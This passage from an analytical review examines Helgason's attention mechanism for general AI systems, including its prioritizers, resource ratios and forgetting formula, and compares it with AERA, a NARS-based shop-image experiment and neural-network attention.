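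Some general entries will be too broad, since the way to lift a cup may not work for a piano. The system starts each new general entry with a utility above the average of the entries it came from, so that it gets tried early. Helgason expects poor entries to fall behind because they earn no rewards. But he describes updating the utility only after a success, as a moving average of the priorities of the goals that the process helped achieve, so failures do not lower it. A process that helped once in a hundred attempts could keep the same utility as one that helped every time. Each entry also has a durability value, which rises with success and determines how long the entry stays in memory. The system would eventually delete a poor entry, but until then it would keep activating the wrong process.

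The Oxford paper had a fourth process that the thesis and the 2014 paper leave out:

| Process in the Oxford paper | Component in Helgason's thesis | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down data biasing | Goal-driven data prioritizer | Raises the saliency of data related to goals and predictions |
| Bottom-up data biasing | Novelty-driven data prioritizer | Raises the saliency of new or unusual data |
| Top-down process biasing | Experience-driven process prioritizer | Raises the activation of processes that helped with similar goals |
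| Bottom-up process biasing | None | Raises the activation of processes that can use the most salient data |

Helgason and colleagues included the fourth process mainly for a new system, which has no history to guide its choice of processes. In the thesis, a system that finds no matching entry has to rely on the general learning abilities of the host architecture.

The fourth process would also help an experienced robot deal with the cat. The simple loop starts with the most activated process, which at this moment is one for moving boxes. Even if the report about the cat is the most salient item, the system may delay processing it because nothing has activated a process that can use it.

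Helgason's car example gives a partial answer. The car has permanent goals, such as not hitting pedestrians, and the processes that carry out each goal always have activation equal to its priority, so they are ready as soon as a pedestrian appears. A robot with a permanent goal of not stepping on animals would react to the cat in the same way, but designers cannot write a permanent goal for every possible surprise.

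### Dividing resources and meeting deadlines

Helgason provides two controls for the processing power that attention uses. The deliberation ratio is the share of the system's total resources that goes to choosing what to do rather than doing it. The focused/alert ratio divides those resources between the goal-driven and novelty-driven prioritizers. Helgason reserves a fixed amount for the process prioritizer, although he lists an adjustable amount among his requirements.

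Suppose the robot spends 20% of its resources on attention, and a quarter of that goes to the process prioritizer. With a focused/alert ratio of 0.8, 12% of the robot's resources would go to data related to goals and 3% to novelty. A low deliberation ratio suits familiar tasks, while a high one suits new goals or unfamiliar surroundings. Helgason wants the system to learn to adjust both ratios itself, but relies on the host architecture to do the learning.

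Helgason suggests that a system should shift resources from novelty to goals as the deadline for an important goal approaches, and shift them back afterwards. This would help a robot finish on time, but the robot would be least alert to unexpected events when it was in a hurry, and perhaps most likely to trip over an obstacle. Helgason says that novelty and goals must each always keep some minimum share of resources, but he doesn't say how much.

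The design relies on small processes that all take roughly the same short time to run, rather than on a component that deals directly with time. The system can therefore predict its own speed and never has to wait long before it can react. If each process took a millisecond and 200 others ranked ahead of the one that handles the cat, the robot would start to deal with the cat after a fifth of a second. With a fixed planning cycle of two seconds, it might have to wait the full two seconds.

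Small processes limit the length of each step, but not the number of steps in a task or the number that rank ahead of it, so they cannot guarantee that the robot meets a deadline. This fits Helgason's softer standard for late answers. He leaves both reasoning about deadlines and balancing the priorities of different goals outside the design's scope, though his predictive heuristics offer some ideas for each.

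### The cost of inspecting everything

The robot can notice the cat only if it examines the data item that reports it. Both data prioritizers should ideally examine every new item, which seems to conflict with the premise that the system has too much data to process. Helgason replies that this examination is a small, fixed calculation. He says that working out what an item means in relation to everything else the system knows takes orders of magnitude more processing.

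The reply is more convincing for novelty than for goals. To score novelty, the system looks up a few categories and counts. To check relevance to goals, it compares each item with its attentional patterns, so the work per item grows with the number of patterns. If 1,000 items arrived each second and the system had 500 patterns, it would make half a million comparisons a second. It could reduce this by indexing the patterns by object, so that it compared a report about the cat only with patterns about the cat. But every process that runs may create new data items, and the system has to examine those too.

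Helgason admits that even this basic examination may take more resources than a system has in a real environment. In that case, he recommends using predictions to decide which data to examine. Where the system has no predictions, it should spread its checks evenly over time so that it does not neglect any sense for long. A robot moving a box has no predictions about cats, so it would notice the cat only if one of these checks happened to include it. In his conclusions, Helgason writes that calculating novelty exactly probably takes too many resources, and he lists testing his approximations as future work.

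### What the system forgets

The system also has to delete data, because its memory is limited. Helgason gives each data item a decay value that starts at 1 and falls over time. The system combines this with saliency to get an "information value", and deletes the items with the lowest information values first. He intends this to protect both very recent items and highly salient ones.

He defines information value in words as the maximum of an item's saliency and decay value, but his formula multiplies the two. Suppose the robot learned some time ago that one end of the shelf is loose. This item still has a saliency of 0.9, but its decay value has fallen to 0.05. A new report about the color of the carpet has a saliency of 0.06 and a decay value of 1.

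| Data item | Saliency | Decay value | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf is loose | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.9 |
| The color of the carpet | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 |

Under the formula, the robot forgets about the loose shelf before it forgets the color of the carpet. Both items score close to zero, so the formula protects neither the salient item nor the recent one. Taking the maximum protects both, as Helgason wanted. The error is easy to correct, but it could do a lot of damage in a working system. Goals are data items too, so the robot could forget an old but important goal unless the host architecture made an exception for goals.

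## What was built and tested, and how the claims fare today

Running a program usually exposes a mistake like the one in the forgetting formula, but nobody had built the complete mechanism when Helgason finished his thesis. Helgason and colleagues still described a full implementation as future work in their 2014 journal paper. The evidence comes instead from a worked example on paper, from AERA, and from a few later projects.

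### The search for a host architecture

Helgason compared four existing architectures with his six requirements. SOAR, LIDA and NARS fall short, mainly because none of them has an explicit mechanism for making predictions and each can observe only part of its own operation. AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, was the only one he knew of that meets all six.

Helgason took the other systems' failure to meet his requirements as a sign that they lack functions critical to general AI. This reasoning is close to circular, because he had drawn the requirements largely from constructivist AI, the method his own colleagues used to build AERA. Nivel worked on both AERA and the attention design, so it is unsurprising that they fit together. Helgason also called AERA "fairly untested".

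His remarks on partial adoption are more useful. He saw no obvious obstacle to adding the novelty-driven prioritizer to NARS, so researchers could have tested that component without waiting for an ideal architecture.

### How AERA directs its attention

AERA's processes are mostly small rules that its developers call models. Each model links a cause to an effect, and AERA can use it in both directions. In Helgason's example, a model links a command to move a box with the box's new position. AERA can use this model to predict the box's position from the command, or to work back from a goal position to the command.

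Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain how AERA decides which models to run. Whenever a data item matches a model, AERA creates a job, which pairs that item with that model. It runs the jobs with the highest priority first. For a job that makes a prediction,

priority = utility of the model × urgency of the item × likelihood of the item

A model's utility depends on the most valuable open goal it has produced, and the most useful model has a utility of 1. Urgency rises as the item's deadline approaches. Likelihood is 1 for a direct observation, while a prediction is only as likely as the models behind it are reliable. An observation with an urgency of 0.8 would give a job a priority of 0.8 with the most useful model and 0.4 with a model half as useful.

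AERA scores the item and the model together, which partly avoids the delays that Helgason's simple loop can cause for important items. But AERA multiplies their values, and a model with no open goals would presumably have a utility of zero. If the household robot ran on AERA and had no goal involving animals, it would probably ignore the cat.

AERA also has a more cautious way of judging its models. It divides the number of correct predictions by the total plus one, while Helgason's predictive heuristics add half a success to the record first:

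| Predictions made | Correct | Helgason's likelihood | AERA's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

In AERA it takes three lucky guesses, rather than two, to outrank a record of 8 in 10.

The published formula for urgency contains a slip:

urgency = 1 − time left ÷ (longest time left for any item + a constant)

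An item whose deadline has passed has no time left, so its urgency is 1, the maximum. But Nivel and colleagues write that an expired goal's urgency falls to zero, which lets AERA cancel the jobs that serve it. The working program presumably follows their description, since otherwise it would favor goals it could no longer achieve.

AERA has mechanisms similar to several parts of Helgason's design. It derives patterns, much like attentional patterns, from goals and predictions and uses them to collect data for learning. When a goal succeeds unexpectedly or a prediction fails, AERA searches the collected data for a possible cause and builds new models from it. It chooses among models by their success rate and by whether they fit the current situation. Helgason considered the result very similar to his own process prioritizer, although his design relies on a record of which processes helped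 with which goals.

Helgason named bottom-up attention as the main difference. AERA treats an event as new only if it contradicts a prediction, and it predicts only what is relevant to its goals. Helgason conceded that people also miss unexpected events, but considered this a biological weakness that engineers need not copy.

Another difference is that AERA filters. According to Helgason, it discards data that share nothing with any of its current patterns. Nivel and colleagues also describe thresholds that exclude unlikely data and unreliable models before AERA calculates any priorities. Because AERA both ranks and filters, its success is not evidence that ranking works better than filtering.

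### The self-driving car example

Helgason called the evaluation in his thesis analytical and conceptual, since a practical one would need a working implementation. He began by proposing a measure for comparing attention mechanisms, which is a system's computing speed divided by the information its surroundings produce each second. If two systems perform the same task equally well, the one with the lower figure has the better attention mechanism, because it needs less processing per byte.

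For people, Helgason used an estimate that the brain performs 100 trillion instructions a second and estimated the incoming information at 75 million bytes a second, which gives about 1.3 million instructions per byte. He inferred that relevant data must need far more than this, since the brain ignores most of what it receives. Efficient code also lets a system do more with the same hardware, so a well-written program could appear to have good attention, a weakness in the measure that he partly acknowledged.

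He then worked through a drive across a city. The car's goals range in priority from 0.2 for arriving on time to 1.0 for not hitting pedestrians. A child on the sidewalk comes into view, and the car starts to track the child. When the child steps into the road, the car predicts a collision. Its process prioritizer brings up five responses learned in a simulator, and the car predicts the result of each:

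| Response | Utility in training | Utility now | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.7 | 0.7 | The car misses the child, but the car behind may hit it |
| Sound the horn | 0.3 | 0.4 | The child has a 30% chance of reacting in time |
| Swerve into the other lane | 0.4 | 0.2 | The car probably hits an oncoming car |
| Swerve onto the sidewalk | 0.3 | 0.0 | The car hits another pedestrian |
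| Do nothing | 0.05 | 0.0 | The car probably hits the child |

Sounding the horn does not interfere with braking, so the car does both. Helgason concluded that the design meets its requirements, and that without it the car would be overloaded with data and fail.

The example shows how the components would work together, but it cannot support that conclusion. Helgason compared five responses by one imaginary car and did not consider how a car with a different design would cope. He wrote that the new utility values come from his predictive heuristics, but he did not show the calculation. The task is also weaker evidence for the design than it seems, because every designer of a self-driving car expects pedestrians and could build a dedicated detector for them. A fairer test of general attention would use a danger that nobody had listed among the car's goals.

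### Learning to conduct an interview

AERA itself was put to a practical test in the HUMANOBS project, where it had to learn how to conduct an interview by watching two people. They spoke over a simulated video call, in which each saw the other as an animated figure at a desk with objects on it. Sensors tracked their movements, and software recognized their words and measured the pitch and pauses in their speech.

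AERA began with a small seed. Nivel and colleagues gave it basic commands such as grabbing and pointing, models of what those commands do, categories for its input, and a few goals, such as getting the interviewer to say "thank you". They ran two experiments:

| | Moving objects | Recycling interview |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One person tells the other where to put cubes and spheres | One person asks the other about materials and recycling |
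| Language | A fixed set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Time spent watching | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

After watching, AERA replaced one of the people and could play either role. It had learned to put words in the right order, point at objects while mentioning them, and take turns. The interviews had a time limit, and AERA had seen the interviewer interrupt when time was about to run out. In a new situation, where a person deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, AERA predicted that the interview would overrun and interrupted.

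One result bears directly on attention. Nivel and colleagues report that AERA learned to interpret "it" as the highest-priority object it was currently processing. If someone said "take the cube" and then "put it there", AERA took "it" to mean the cube, because the cube mattered most to its goals at that point.

AERA learned an impressive amount from so small a seed, but the way it was tested qualifies the absence of errors. The researchers tested it only after it had watched enough to accurately predict all the major types of event. They checked for errors themselves by inspecting the videos. In the experiment with cubes and spheres, the people AERA watched were two of its developers. In the recycling interview, the researchers limited the speech recognizer to the 100 permitted words because it made too many mistakes otherwise.

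The experiments provide even less evidence about attention. Nivel and colleagues do not say what hardware they used. AERA can record what share of its jobs it cancels, but they do not report it, so it is unclear whether AERA was ever short of processing power. They also built tools that let AERA monitor and adjust its own operation, but did not use them in the demonstration. They therefore did not test the system's attention to its own operation, which Helgason and Thórisson considered essential for a system that rebuilds itself.

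### Tests with attention switched off

Nivel and colleagues do not report repeating the interviews with AERA running its jobs in random order, which would be the obvious way to measure what attention contributed. They also do not report any runs in which they varied the settings that control attention.

OpenAERA's *Publications* page, the project's own list of key papers, continues to 2023, but none of the titles after 2014 is about attention. The later papers deal with subjects such as cumulative learning, causal reasoning and systems that explain their own decisions.

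The nearest thing to an on/off test used a different system, a program developed at the networking company Cisco to identify products and shelves in pictures of a shop. Latapie, Kilic and colleagues, including Thórisson and Wang, describe it in *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021). The program turned each picture into rectangles and used NARS to work out what they were.

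One scene had 152 rectangles: 107 products, 16 shelves and 29 other things. NARS received 1,478 statements about them and performed poorly. The team then added a "focus of attention", which starts with the largest rectangle that has others inside it and works through its neighbors from large to small. NARS reasons about one such group at a time. The groups overlap, and if NARS classifies a rectangle differently in two groups, it keeps the answer with more support.

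Average accuracy rose from 46.30% to 94.73%. The gain was large partly because the program did so badly before. In the scene with 152 rectangles, calling them all products would have been right 70% of the time.

The test supports the idea that a reasoning system does badly when it has too much to consider at once. It provides little evidence about Helgason's mechanism, because people chose the rule for grouping rectangles and the program faced no deadlines or sudden events. The rule also divides a large problem into smaller ones, whereas Helgason's mechanism has to select which work to leave undone.

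A year later, Thórisson and Wang returned to the subject without Helgason, in *Neurosymbolic Systems of Perception and Cognition* (2022), written with Latapie, Kilic and colleagues. They argue that quick, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking differ largely in how attention works. They describe AERA's attention as control of resources throughout the system, but their evidence that attention improves performance is the same shop experiment. They also report that their system detected all 30 events, such as memory leaks, that they introduced into a computer network, each within a minute. They do not compare the system with a version that lacked attention.

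### Comparison with neural networks

Neural networks are the strongest challenge to the claim of "absolute necessity". Large language models, for example, can write, translate and program without ranking explicit goals, data items and processes in the way Helgason proposed.

One interpretation is that these systems show the design is unnecessary. A standard transformer gives some pieces of its input more weight than others, but it still processes every piece. This is close to what Helgason called the lower limit of attention, where all information is processed uniformly. He expected computers to become much more powerful within a decade, which he thought might make it practical to calculate novelty accurately. More powerful computers also made it practical to process far more of the input, with less careful selection.

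The other interpretation is that these systems meet the same need in different ways. If a neural network controls a robot, people decide which cameras the robot has, how detailed the pictures are and how often the network receives them. Training teaches the network which parts of its input matter. Researchers who work with neural networks also accept the basic premise. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) states that an agent with finite computing power must attend to the most relevant things.

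When transformers were newer, neural attention differed clearly from attention as resource management. The 2021 survey *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* found that most neural attention selected data, and that no systems yet used it to choose tasks or distribute computing time. In 2022, Latapie and colleagues likewise called it a narrow form of resource control, and objected that a transformer considers only a limited window of recent input. Since then, developers have built language models that reason for longer on harder problems, and users can often set a model's reasoning effort. This resembles Helgason's deliberation ratio, but controlling how long a model works on a problem does not by itself enable it to detect more urgent events.

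Helgason's argument concerns machines that have to find out what matters while their surroundings keep changing. Language models are a hard case for it because their developers did not build them for one job. But a person usually gives the model its task and much of the material it needs, and can wait while it works.

Neural networks still need attention in the broad sense of some way to select what to process, and their designers and training provide much of it. But language models can evidently do useful work without a single explicit mechanism that ranks everything in the system. Controlling Helgason's imaginary exploration robot would be a much better test of whether neural networks can always manage without such a mechanism.
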